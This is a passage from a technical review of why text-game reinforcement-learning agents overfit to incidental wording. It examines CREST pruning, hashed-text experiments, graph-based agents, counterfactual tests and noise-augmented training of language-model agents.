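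An existing model, txt2π, won 98% of the training games and 2.5% of the test games. Random play won 7.8% of the training games, so the low test score suggests that the agent was following the old roles rather than guessing. Hanjie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to the role assignments in training. A model that received the roles as symbols, with no text, also fell from 89% in training to 18% on the test, so reading was not the only obstacle. Their own model, which matches each figure to the sentence about it and then acts on the role in that sentence, won 88% in training and 85% on the test.

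An agent may not need the meaning of the text to win a game it has trained on. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (2021) replaced every observation and command with a hash, a code computed from the text that preserves none of its meaning. In almost all the games, an agent trained on the codes scored at least as well as one trained on the words. Reducing each observation to the name of the location lowered the scores, so the rest of the text did help, if only to distinguish one situation from another. But because two descriptions that differ by a single word have unrelated codes, an agent that relies on the codes cannot apply what it has learned to a room it has never visited.

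## Does deleting the irrelevant words restore performance on new games?

If incidental words mislead an agent, removing them from the text should help it in new games. Chaudhury and colleagues tested this with a method called Context Relevant Episodic State Truncation (CREST). After training on 25 easy Coin Collector games, their agent won 82% of unseen games, compared with 32% for the same network reading the full text. The gain was larger in hard mode. But CREST suits Coin Collector unusually well, because the words an agent needs to read are almost the same as the words it needs to type.

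### How CREST decides which words to delete

CREST trains two agents. The first reads the full text and overfits, but it wins its training games. Its commands in those games are therefore correct, even if it chose them for the wrong reasons, and CREST uses them as a guide to which words matter. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a base agent on the full text by Q-learning.
2. Run it on each training game k and collect all the words in its commands in a set, A_k.
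3. Score every word in that game's observations by its similarity to the closest word in A_k.
4. Delete the words that score below a threshold.
5. Train a second agent, with the same design and training method, on the words that remain.

The score of a word w in game k is

C(w, A_k) = max D(w, a), over all words a in A_k

D is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two words, which are vectors that lie close together when words have related meanings:

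D(w, a) = (w · a) / (‖w‖ ‖a‖)

A word's similarity to itself is 1, and unrelated words score near 0. Chaudhury and colleagues tried embeddings from Word2Vec, GloVe and ConceptNet. Word2Vec and GloVe derive theirs from which words appear near each other in large collections of text, while ConceptNet is a store of common-sense relations between concepts.

In the paper's example, CREST cuts the text "typical kind of place there is an exit to the east" down to "exit east". Suppose the base agent's commands in that game were "go east", "go north" and "take coin", so that A_k contains "go", "take", "east", "north" and "coin". The scores below are invented, except for the 1, but they lead to the same result.

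| Word | Closest command word | Score | Kept at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "typical" | "coin" | 0.10 | No |
| "kind" | "take" | 0.20 | No |
| "place" | "go" | 0.35 | No |
| "exit" | "go" | 0.55 | Yes |
| "east" | "east" | 1 | Yes |

A_k covers the whole game because comparing each observation only with the command issued at that step could reveal the right command. In a room where the agent should go east, CREST might keep "east" and delete "west". The second agent could then learn to copy whichever direction remained, which would be useless in a new game, where nobody knows the right command in advance. With commands from the whole game, the wrong exits usually remain in the text too.

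In a new game there are no commands from the base agent, so CREST pools the sets from all N training games:

G = A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ A_N

It then scores each word by C(w, G). Because G contains every A_k, a word's score in a new game is at least as high as its score in any training game, so at the same threshold the agent may see words in new games that CREST deleted during training. This hardly matters in Coin Collector, since a long route uses most of the possible command words. It could matter more in a cooking game, where each recipe uses different ingredients.

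### Scores on unseen games

Chaudhury and colleagues tested four versions of CREST in the same way as the unpruned agents, again scoring each version by the share of unseen games it won.

| Mode | Training games | ConceptNet with attention | Word2Vec with attention | GloVe with attention | ConceptNet without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Easy | 50 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
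| Easy | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Medium | 50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 500 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Hard | 50 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Hard | 100 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

No unpruned agent won more than 8% of the hard games, so the 0.93 and 0.88 in the ConceptNet column are far too high to be due to chance. The small drop between 50 and 100 hard games is within the margin of error for a 20-game test.

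Chaudhury and colleagues say that CREST matches earlier methods with 10 to 20 times fewer games. In easy mode, the 20-fold figure is about right, since the agent scored 0.82 with pruning and 25 training games, and 0.87 without pruning and 500 games. In medium mode, the agent without pruning scored 0.82 with 500 games. With pruning, it scored 0.67 with 50 games and passed 0.82 with 100, a fifth as many as it needed without pruning.

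The second agent also learned in fewer episodes than the unpruned agents, and its score on validation games rose along with its training score, though it overfitted slightly if training went on too long. The procedure still takes two training runs, because the second agent can't start training until the base agent has finished.

The agents trained on 15-room games also did well on longer routes. These are the scores for ConceptNet with attention:

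| Training set | 15 rooms | 20 rooms | 25 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 easy games | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 50 easy games | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 50 medium games | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 100 medium games | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 50 hard games | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 100 hard games | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Most of these scores fall no faster than they would at a constant error rate, and the hard-mode scores barely fall. This suggests that the agents learned a rule that doesn't depend on the length of the route. The agent trained on 100 medium games may be an exception. It won 77% of the 25-room games, compared with the roughly 92% expected at a constant error rate.

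### Attention, the threshold and the choice of embedding

On small training sets, attention alone did little for agents that read the full text. The effect of pruning alone depended on the games' difficulty. After training on 50 easy games, the agent with pruning but no attention scored 0.50, about the same as the 0.53 of the agent with neither, while the agent with both scored 0.93. Pruning alone raised the score from 0.02 to 0.75 after 50 medium games, and from 0 to 0.62 after 50 hard ones.

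If the threshold is too high, CREST deletes relevant words and the second agent fails even in training. A threshold that is too low leaves most of the filler in place, so the agent overfits again. Chaudhury and colleagues got the best validation scores with a threshold of 0.5 in easy games and 0.7 in medium games. They used 20 validation games, so the agent with 25 training games in effect drew on 45. A developer with only 25 games in total would have to either set some aside to tune the threshold or guess its value.

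The choice of embedding can matter even more. GloVe with attention had the best score after 50 easy games, but after 50 hard games it won only 10%, against 77% for Word2Vec and 93% for ConceptNet. Command words such as "east" can't explain the gap, because a word's similarity to itself is exactly 1 in any embedding, so CREST keeps them at any threshold. The gap must come from the other words CREST kept or deleted, or from chance variation between training runs. GloVe may have kept enough filler for the agent to tell the training rooms apart. *Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Text-Based Policy Learning* (Chaudhury, Sen and colleagues, 2021) makes chance a less likely explanation, because it also reports a gap for 25 hard games, where GloVe scored 0.17 and ConceptNet 0.57.

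The embeddings also give CREST information from outside the game, such as the connection between "exit" and "go", which the unpruned agents had to learn from rewards alone. The comparison between the pruned and unpruned agents therefore measures the combined effect of deleting words and knowing which words to delete. Yuan and colleagues had considered the need for pre-trained embeddings a drawback of an earlier text-game method.

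### Why the method fits Coin Collector so well

A winning agent in Coin Collector uses only seven words in its commands: "go", "take", "coin" and the four directions. The same words in a room description show where the exits are and whether the coin is there. Any filter that keeps command words therefore keeps almost all the relevant information, including the direction of the right move.

The base agent contributes little to this, because its training amounts to finding the seven command words that work, and someone who knew the game's rules could list those without training an agent. A useful control would be to delete every word except those seven, which requires no embeddings. If an agent trained on that text did as well, the similarity scores would add nothing in this game.

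Pruning helps by making rooms look alike, though the agent still has to choose among the exits. In all the observations that Chaudhury and colleagues print, the exits appear in alphabetical order. If CREST left only the exits, a middle room in an easy game would therefore have one of six descriptions, one for each pair of directions. Twenty-five easy games have about 325 such rooms, so each description would fit roughly 54 of them, and the right exit would differ from room to room. An agent can't memorize an answer for "east, west" when half the rooms with that description require east and the other half west. It has to remember where it came from, as the general rule requires.

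The effect is even greater in hard mode. The middle rooms on the route all have four exits, so they would all have the same description, and each dead end would have one of four descriptions. The agent would have to work out its next move from its own earlier commands, as it does under the anticlockwise rule that Yuan and colleagues found.

In practice, CREST's filter keeps more than the exits because it scores words without regard to their meaning in the sentence. The filler phrases that Chaudhury and colleagues print include "You begin to take stock of what's in the room" and "everything will go great". The command words "take" and "go" get a score of 1 under the formula, so they stay in the text at any threshold, though here they have nothing to do with taking the coin or moving. The agents' high scores show that they usually played well despite such leftover words.

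Deleting an essential word would do more harm than keeping an irrelevant one, and a word can be essential without resembling any command. In the earlier example of a door that is "locked" or "not locked", the word "not" reverses the right action, but it is not similar to "go" or "east". CREST would probably delete it and make the two descriptions identical.

### When there are very few games

Agents still need a varied training set even with pruning. The 2021 paper, which introduces a different method based on logical rules, also tested CREST on smaller training sets. With ConceptNet and attention, the agent won none of the unseen easy games after training on 5 games, and 30% after training on 10. It won 8% of the unseen medium games after training on 10 games, and 25% after training on 25.

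By the same count as before, 5 easy games still contain about 65 middle rooms, or around 11 for each pair of exits. Giving one fixed answer for each pair of exits would fail in many of these rooms, but the agent did not find the general rule. It may have memorized routes instead, since it has a memory and could use the sequence of exits to tell which of the five games it is playing.

Chaudhury and colleagues also tried an even cleaner input in 2021. They gave the memoryless LSTM-DQN a list of facts with no filler, such as "has exit east has exit south has visited south". The visited exits make up for the missing memory. In an easy game, the agent only has to take the exit it has not yet used. It won 42% of unseen easy games after training on 25 games and 33% after training on 50. In medium games, it won 85% after training on 25. Q-learning may therefore not find even a very simple rule when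 the text is clean.

### The cooking-game check

Chaudhury and colleagues recognized that the training and test games in Coin Collector share nearly all their command words. To see whether the method could work elsewhere, they turned to cooking games, where a new game can contain unfamiliar foods. They got the commands for 20 training games from an oracle, a program that knows the solution. The nouns in these commands were "onion", "potato", "parsley", "apple", "counter", "pepper", "meal", "water", "fridge" and "carrot". They then used ConceptNet embeddings to score words that were missing from the commands.

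| Word | Score | Kept at a threshold of 0.4? |
|---|---|---|
| "cilantro" | 0.71 | Yes |
| "oven" | 0.52 | Yes |
| "cheese" | 0.48 | Yes |
| "stove" | 0.48 | Yes |
| "banana" | 0.45 | Yes |
| "table" | 0.43 | Yes |
| "chop" | 0.39 | No |
| "cookbook" | 0.30 | No |
| "knife" | 0.13 | No |

The embeddings work well for food words. "Cilantro" never occurs in a training command, but its embedding is close to that of "parsley", so it would stay in the text the agent reads. A filter using only a plain list of command words would remove it.

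Chaudhury and colleagues describe "knife" as the one exception and suggest a threshold of 0.4. That threshold would remove "cookbook" and "chop" as well as "knife", and all three words matter. In *LeDeepChef*, Adolphs and Hofmann (2019) built an agent for these games that keeps a list of the utilities a recipe needs, such as the knife and the stove. Their agent considers the command "examine cookbook" only when the room description mentions a cookbook, so it would never read the recipe if a filter deleted that word.

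Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would keep "knife" but would probably also keep much of the filler. More varied training commands would work better, because a single command containing "knife" would raise the word's score to 1. This check only measured word scores. Chaudhury and colleagues did not train an agent on the pruned cooking text, so it is unknown how much the missing words would lower its performance.

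CREST's developers acknowledge that the method assumes new games have similar goals and objects to the training games, so an agent that learned to pick up a coin will not have to eat an apple. For larger changes, they suggest adding outside data that overlaps with the new games, and they point out that big differences between training and test conditions are a problem for supervised learning too. This is a fair defence of the Coin Collector results, which concern new games of the same kind, but it leaves open whether similarity to command words is a good measure of relevance in games where the agent must read about things it never names in a command.

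### Pruning web pages for language-model agents

Agents that use web browsers face the same problem on a much larger scale. In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate recorded web sessions, in which a single page could run to 180,000 tokens. Like CREST, their pruning step uses the correct action to decide what to keep. It finds the page element that the expert clicked or typed in and removes every element more than w positions away.

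Pruning at least halved the training time, but it did not reliably improve success on unfamiliar websites. For two of the three models, scores changed by at most about three percentage points. Pruning lowered the third model, Qwen3-8B, from 59.4% to 40.3% on MiniWob, a set of small web tasks. The model had scored 61.1% before any of this training. Training on a random fifth of the pruned steps left it at 61.4%, so short pages alone do not explain the drop.

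This kind of pruning has a weakness that CREST avoids. The correct element is nearly always in the middle of the window, so a model could learn to pick the middle element without reading the goal. That strategy would be useless on a new website, where nobody has marked the correct element. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues got better results when they combined pruning with selecting training steps, favouring those that were relevant to the goal and different from one another.

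Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) measured relevance directly in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*. They took successful sessions and looked for the smallest set of page pieces whose removal made the agent fail. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks with pages of 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, these sets contained about two pieces on average. A pruning method passes the test on a page if it keeps the whole set.

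Methods that rank page elements by their similarity to the task passed less often than methods that ask a language model to choose, especially when they had to delete most of the page. *FocusAgent* (2025) similarly argues that embeddings struggle with navigation, where the agent has to understand what a button or link is for. But asking a language model is slow in Enomoto and colleagues' tests, where FocusAgent took 106 seconds to prune one WorkArena page, while a similarity search took about 3.

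Enomoto and colleagues then optimized a small pruning program for each of two benchmarks. The programs made the agents 2.2 and 3.1 times faster per step, but the agents kept only 84% and 89% of their original success rates. These agents were not overfitted to a few websites, so there was no overfitting for pruning to correct, and the lost information made them worse.

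## How much of the failure do incidental words explain?

After training on 25 easy Coin Collector games, an agent lost 68% of new games without pruning and 18% with it, which suggests that incidental words cause most of the failures there. But an agent can also fail in a new game for reasons unrelated to wording. When Adhikari and colleagues replaced the text in a set of cooking games with an exact record of the game's state, the agent still did far worse on new games than on its training games.

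### The rival explanations

| Explanation | Why the agent fails in a new game | What should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental words | A familiar name or phrase prompts the wrong action | Different wording for the same map |
| Memorized maps and recipes | The agent repeats what worked in a training game | More maps and recipes, however they are worded |
| Weak exploration | The agent never learned to search for what it can't see | A reward for entering new rooms, or a view of the whole map |
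| Poor memory | The agent forgets which exits it has tried | A network with memory, or a complete record of the state |
| Lack of word knowledge | The agent doesn't know what an unfamiliar word means | Word vectors or a language model trained on other text |

These explanations overlap. An agent that has memorized a map must recognize its current room to use the map, and the room's name is a convenient cue. An agent that can't remember which exits it has tried may also rely on room names to win its training games.

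Two of the agents that Yuan and colleagues trained on 500 hard Coin Collector games did better than the others on new games. One was the agent with the anticlockwise rule, and the other had the discovery bonus, a recurrent network and the text of its last four observations. All the agents had read the same kind of filler, so filler alone cannot explain why these two generalized better.

### Cooking games without the text

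Adhikari and colleagues tested agents on cooking games at several difficulty levels. At level 3, the recipe has one ingredient, which needs no cutting or cooking, and the house has nine locations, so the agent mainly has to find things. Each game is worth three points.

The basic text agent, Tr-DQN, is a memoryless LSTM-DQN whose text encoder is a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. Tr-DRQN adds memory, and Tr-DRQN+ adds both memory and a discovery bonus.

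Another agent receives no description at all. The game program gives it the true state as a graph, with a node for each room, object and person, and labelled links for facts such as "the kitchen is north of the bedroom". The graph covers the whole house, including rooms the agent has not visited. These are the level 3 scores, as percentages of the available points:

| Agent's input | Training, 20 games | Test, 20 games | Training, 100 games | Test, 100 games |
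|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Tr-DQN) | 69.3 | 16.7 | 66.1 | 38.3 |
| Text, with memory (Tr-DRQN) | 76.6 | 28.3 | 71.7 | 36.7 |
| Text, with memory and bonus (Tr-DRQN+) | 78.0 | 35.0 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| True graph | 95.6 | 33.3 | 97.9 | 68.3 |
| True graph and text | 80.9 | 30.0 | 67.7 | 55.0 |

The true-graph agent had a generalization gap of 62 points after 20 games and 30 points after 100, slightly larger than Tr-DQN's gaps of 53 and 28. So a large gap can exist without any incidental words in a description. Poor memory can't explain the graph agent's gap either, because the graph shows where everything is at every step, so the agent doesn't need to remember or search. It most likely memorized the training houses. With only 20 houses, it can learn which way to go in each one without learning how to work out a route from the graph.

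The 20 test games offer 60 points in total. After 20 training games, Tr-DQN scored 10 and the true-graph agent scored 20, so the true-graph agent recovered 10 of the 50 points that Tr-DQN missed. After 100 training games, they scored 23 and 41, so it recovered 18 of the 37 missed points. Part of this gain must come from seeing the whole house, so removing incidental text probably recovered fewer points than these totals.

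With 20 training games, memory and exploration could account for all of the graph's advantage. Tr-DRQN+, which reads the full text, scored 21 points, one more than the true-graph agent. With 100 training games, Tr-DRQN+ scored only 20 points, less than half of the true-graph agent's 41.

#### Adding the text back

The agent that received both the graph and the text provides a more direct test of whether text does harm. The graph already contains the full state, so the text adds nothing the agent needs. With 100 level 3 training games, adding the text lowered the test score by 13 points and the training score by 30. If incidental words mainly caused overfitting, the training score should have stayed high. The extra text seems instead to have made the games harder to learn. Adhikari and colleagues suggest that redundant text may confuse the agent.

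They repeated the comparison at five levels, the last of which mixes the other four, with both sizes of training set. Adding the text lowered the test score in nine of the ten cases. The largest drop, from 90 to 56, was at level 2 with 100 training games. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the text, because an agent with two inputs also needs an extra part of the network to combine them.

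An agent can score low on the test because it never learned to play the training games well, even if it generalizes. At level 1, where the house has a single room, Tr-DQN scored 63.4 in training and 62.5 on the test after 100 games. The true-graph agent scored 96 in training and 100 on the test.

#### How far to trust the comparison

A training score is the highest score that each run reached, averaged over three runs, while a test score comes from the version of the agent that did best on the validation games. This can produce odd results, such as the true-graph agent's level 2 scores of 53 in training and 90 on the test after 100 games. All the level 3 test scores are whole numbers of points out of 60, which suggests that each one comes from a single agent.

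With only 20 test games, the difference between 16.7 and 33.3 could be due to chance, but the true-graph agent's drop from 95.6 to 33.3 is much too large to be explained that way.

The graph also contains many irrelevant facts. A level 3 game has about 34 objects on average, but the recipe needs only one ingredient. Each node carries information from the words in its name, and the agent still chooses among commands written as text, so the agent could associate a move with "bedroom" or with an object it never uses. Dropping the description removes the filler but leaves other details that an agent can use to recognize a training game.

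### Belief graphs learned from text

An ordinary player has no access to the true state, so Adhikari and colleagues also built an agent called GATA that constructs its own graph as it reads. Its belief graph is a table of numbers between −1 and 1, each representing the agent's confidence that a certain relation holds between two entities. The table covers 10 relations and 99 entities, whose names the researchers supplied.

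They first trained the network that updates the graph on a separate set of cooking games. In one version it learned to reconstruct each observation from the graph, and in another to distinguish the real observation from a randomly chosen one. They then froze this network and trained the rest of the agent by Q-learning.

The second version, given only its belief graph, scored 51.5% in training and 51.7% on the test after training on 100 level 3 games. Its training score was about 15 percentage points lower than Tr-DQN's and its test score 13 higher, as one would expect if the text had helped Tr-DQN memorize its training games. When the agent received the text as well as the belief graph, its training score rose to 73.6% and its test score fell to 46.7%, although that drop is only three of the 60 points available in the test games.

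Across all ten settings, the version with both inputs beat Tr-DQN on the test by an average of 24%, compared with 20% for the belief graph alone. GATA had also learned from additional games before its main training, which may explain some of its advantage over Tr-DQN.

The belief graph is an imperfect record of facts. Training a network to reconstruct observations can encourage it to keep information about the filler, and Adhikari and colleagues acknowledge that some features may reflect the grammar that generated the text. To check what the graphs contained, they trained a linear classifier to predict the relations between pairs of entities from them. On new games, it was right for 78% of pairs with the first version's graphs and 75% with the second's, compared with 97% for true graphs.

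The researchers also tried an agent that writes its beliefs as explicit facts, such as "toolbox in shed", which leaves no room for filler. When it used only these facts and not the text, even its best version did slightly worse than Tr-DQN on average. The researchers blame errors that build up as the agent revises its list of facts, so removing filler helps only if the facts are accurate.

### High scores without meaning

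In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht replaced the text with hashes, which have no meaning but still distinguish one situation from another. They gave the agent a fixed random vector for each hash.

The agents trained separately on each of 12 human-written adventure games, including *Zork I*, for 100,000 steps per game. The table shows the average score as a share of each game's maximum. The final score is the average over the last 100 training episodes.

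| Agent's input | Final score | Highest score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Hashed text | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Location name and readable commands | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The agent with hashed text had a lower final score than the text agent only in *Zork I*, with 35.5 points against 39.4. In *Pentari* it scored 51.9 against the text agent's 26.5. The agent that read only the location name found routes to similar high scores but could not repeat them reliably, since one name can cover several situations.

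When an agent trains and plays in the same game, it can therefore score well by recognizing each situation and remembering which command worked. A good score there is no evidence that the agent understands what it reads. But the text agent may still have used some of the meaning, because two agents can reach similar scores in different ways. The experiment also doesn't show that a phrase misled any agent. A hashed agent can't learn to respond to a single phrase, because each code stands for a whole text.

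The experiment also doesn't show how these agents would do in new games, and Yao and colleagues recommend testing on a separate set of unseen games. They did run one transfer test, in which they kept the text encoder from an agent trained on *Zork I* and trained the rest of the network on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. This agent scored lower than the hashed agent, which had no learned encoder to transfer and scored about 0.3 out of 7. What the text encoder learned in *Zork I* thus seems to have hurt the agent in *Zork III*. Yao and colleagues suggest that the encoder had overfitted to the value estimates from *Zork I*.

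#### Familiar and unfamiliar vocabulary

Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested hashed text on games with familiar and unfamiliar vocabulary. The agent had to tidy a house, for example by putting a dirty whisk in the dishwasher. They compared hashing with GloVe word vectors and with two language models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, whose weights they kept fixed. These are the scores in medium-difficulty games, where 1 is the maximum:

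| Text encoder | Familiar vocabulary | Unfamiliar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed text | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| GloVe | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| ALBERT | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Outside the easy games, the hashed agent did as well as the GloVe agent when the vocabulary was familiar. It may have recognized whole commands that had earned rewards before, since the same command has the same code in every game. That would not help with new objects, where its score fell by about three quarters. In easy games, it scored 0.31 against the GloVe agent's 0.83, even with familiar words.

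Knowledge of words therefore matters when new games contain new objects. *An Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Text-based Games* (2022) notes that 100 TextWorld games may contain only about 50,000 words, with little variety, while language models are trained on billions. Zelinka adds that shared words are not enough if the phrases differ. Unfamiliar wording should matter less in Coin Collector, where new games use the same few directions and many of the same templates. It also can't explain all of the true-graph agent's gap in the cooking games, because that agent already had word vectors trained on 600 billion tokens of web text.

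### A counterfactual test for text games

A counterfactual test changes one part of the text, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the agent's action changes. Suppose an agent has won an easy Coin Collector game in which it goes south into the study and then west. The study has exits to the north and west. Three changes would separate the main possibilities:

1. Rename the study after a training room where the right move was east, and keep the exits.
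2. Keep the name "study", but replace the west exit with an east exit.
3. Show the agent the opening description, then give it blank text while the game carries out its commands.

| What the agent learned | New name | New exit | Blank text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Still goes west | Goes east | Gets lost |
| Room lookup | Tries to go east | Still tries to go west | Gets lost |
| Memorized route | Still goes west | Still tries to go west | Reaches the coin |

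The new name should be one the agent has already read, because an unfamiliar word could itself change the action. A name that went with a specific direction, such as east, also makes the prediction more precise, because confusion alone would give no particular reason to expect that direction. If the agent has memory, the tester should keep everything the agent reads before reaching the study the same. The same method works for phrase triggers if the tester replaces a filler phrase instead of a name. In the blank-text test, a limit of 15 commands would prevent the agent from reaching the coin by wandering.

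In a cooking game, a tester could change the recipe in the cookbook but keep the house the same. If the agent still fetches the old ingredient, it is ignoring the cookbook.

This test would also be more precise than counting wins. If renaming changed the action in 10% of the roughly 325 middle rooms in 25 easy games, the standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points, assuming the rooms are independent.

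#### Measuring the share due to wording

The three changes show how an agent wins its training games. A tester could measure how much of its failure in new games is due to wording by describing each new room in many ways while keeping the exits and the last command the same. TextWorld could supply these versions, since Côté and colleagues designed it to give precise control over the language of its games.

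Let p_m be the share of wordings for which the agent chooses correctly in room m, and let p be the average over all rooms. The variance in whether a choice is correct then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m

The first part comes from the wording and the second from differences between rooms. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time overall. If it is right for 90% of the wordings in every room, the wording accounts for all of the variation. If it is always right in 90% of the rooms and always wrong in the rest, the wording accounts for none of it, and the cause must be something else, such as a poor rule for certain exits.

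### Existing tests that come close

No study seems to have run all three parts of this test on text-game agents, though one may exist. Gruppi and colleagues came closest. They trained agents on a game, then reworded its text without changing the task, either with a paraphrasing program or by replacing words with synonyms and more general terms. In *Zork I*, the hashed agent scored no points in the reworded games. An agent whose language model had continued to learn from the game's rewards got worse, while one with a fixed language model kept its score.

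These changes affected relevant words, incidental words and commands, so they don't show which words the agents had relied on. Gruppi and colleagues found one suggestive association in the language model trained on *Zork I*. Its vector for "bloody axe" had moved towards its vector for "kitchen" because the two appeared together in a rewarded situation. The researchers did not test whether this association changed the agent's actions.

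Other researchers have run parts of the test on agents built on language models. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026) describes a room-name test for agents that also use images. After the agent chooses a room where people should gather, the experimenters swap that room's name with another's. The agent should still choose the same room if it relies on the layout and objects, but switch if it relies on names. A control with unchanged text measures how often the choice varies anyway.

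A changed text can also be harder to understand, so a lower score does not prove that training caused the problem. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) uses ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. When the experimenters paraphrased the instructions, the success rate of an agent trained by reinforcement learning fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. But the success rate of a larger model without this training also fell, from 82.1% to about 60%, so much of the trained agent's drop may be due to the paraphrased instructions being harder.

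*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same model before and after it learned to imitate successful episodes. The paper renames the actions in ALFWorld but keeps their descriptions and effects. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 46 with the original names and 47 and 52 with two sets of new ones. After training, it scored 51 with the original names but only 36.5 and 37.5 with the new ones. The new names did not lower the model's score before training, so the later drop suggests that training made the model rely on the original names.

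Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) made the opposite change in *Look Before You Leap*. They moved objects to different places in 274 ALFWorld tasks but kept the objects' names, so a mug from the kitchen counter might now be in a bedroom drawer. They also made versions with extra steps or similar-looking objects. An agent trained by reinforcement learning only to complete tasks did substantially worse under these changes. The relocated tasks also require the agent to search, so a failure on them could be due to either memorized locations or weak exploration.

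## What else makes text-reading agents generalize from few environments?

CREST deletes incidental words before the agent reads the text. Researchers have also tried varying the irrelevant text, preserving what a language model has already learned about words, converting text into facts, and replacing Q-learning with another training method. Most of this work dates from 2021 to 2024, but newer experiments on language-model agents test some of the same ideas.

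### Varying the irrelevant text

Both adding and deleting irrelevant text can make training games harder to recognize. An agent needs log₂ 25, or about 4.6, bits of information to tell 25 equally common games apart. A room name supplies some of that information if it stays the same in every episode, but not if the game redraws it at random on every visit.

Suppose the game in the two-room model draws the k incidental words for both rooms from one shared pool, with a new draw on every visit. Each word then occurs equally often with east and west, so its weight ends at zero. The weights on the last commands end at +1 and −1, which together encode the general rule.

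Now suppose the game keeps the fixed words and adds random ones. The random words' weights still end at zero, but the fixed words keep their weights of ±1/(k + 1), so the agent makes the same mistakes. In this model, extra text doesn't help unless the fixed text also changes. It might still help a network that responds to combinations of words, because an added sentence can disrupt a lookup that depends on the whole description.

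Liu and colleagues tested the second approach by adding random text to the descriptions while training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They used policy gradients to train the model in one environment at a time, then tested it in others. The environments included ALFWorld; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target. In ALFWorld, they inserted sentences about invented objects, such as a greasy tray near the sink, at random points in the description. One ALFWorld setting had about 25 extra sentences in every observation. In WebShop they added advertisements and unsuitable products, and in Sokoban they added unreachable objects outside the grid. The rewards and the effects of actions stayed the same.

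The table shows success rates, in percent, for a model that had already had brief training in WebShop.

| Trained in | Tested in | Before this training | After training on ordinary text | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.2 | 23.8 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 12.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8 | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.5 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
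| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Sokoban | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.0 | 24.8 |

The added text raised all four scores in ALFWorld and WebShop, but all four stayed below their starting levels. The text therefore reduced the damage from training but did not teach the model anything new about those environments. Both Sokoban scores fell slightly. For each training environment, the total of the two test scores rose by 20% to 30%, less than the 33% to 43% the paper lists.

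Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that had first learned to imitate example episodes, some of them unsuccessful. Seven of nine test scores rose, but only one rose by more than 3 points. Across both experiments, success in the training environment rose or fell by at most 4 points, so the extra text did not make the tasks much harder to learn, though Liu and colleagues warn that larger amounts can.

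Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the amount of information in the observation. In their view, an agent that has to pick out the useful parts of a long text learns to search for them, which helps elsewhere. The gains could also arise because the changing text breaks up associations with fixed details. A control could separate the two explanations by adding the same amount of text but keeping it fixed across all episodes of a task. If the amount of text matters, rather than the changes, fixed text should help just as much. Liu and colleagues did not run this control. They also tested in entirely different environments, so their results don't show whether added text would help an agent trained on 25 games win the 26th.

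It is also hard to be sure that added text is irrelevant. The list of invented objects for ALFWorld includes knives, and one ALFWorld task is to find two knives and put them in a drawer. A sentence about a knife that isn't there could send the agent looking for it.

#### Several formats for the same information

Another approach is to present the same situation in several ways. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, wrote four prompt formats with the same goal, observation, inventory and list of possible actions. One format changed the order, another used tags, and a third turned everything into ordinary prose. They trained language models with 78 million to 1.3 billion parameters on household tasks. When trained on a single format, the two smallest models succeeded more than 90% of the time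 with it, but success fell by around 30% with some of the others.

They then compared two remedies. The first was to train on all four formats. The second was to train on one format but add a contrastive loss, which compares the model's internal vectors for different prompts:

loss = max(0, 1 + d_same − d_different)

Here d_same is the squared distance between the vectors for one situation in two formats, and d_different is the squared distance between the vectors for two different situations. The loss reaches zero only when the first distance is smaller than the second by at least 1. These are the success rates on a fifth format that neither group of models had trained on:

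| Model size | Trained on four formats | Trained on one format with the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| 78 million | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 780 million | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The internal vectors suggest why the contrastive loss did better. After the smallest model was trained on all four formats without this loss, its vectors for different situations in the same format still had a similarity of 0.99, while those for the same situation in different formats had a similarity of only 0.37. With the contrastive loss, these figures were 0.91 and 0.81. Training on four formats alone had taught the model to act well in each one, but not that they were equivalent.

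The contrastive loss requires texts that are known to mean the same thing. TextWorld's generator could produce them automatically by describing the same room with different names and filler phrases. Aissi and colleagues changed only the format, so their experiment does not test changes in names or filler phrases.

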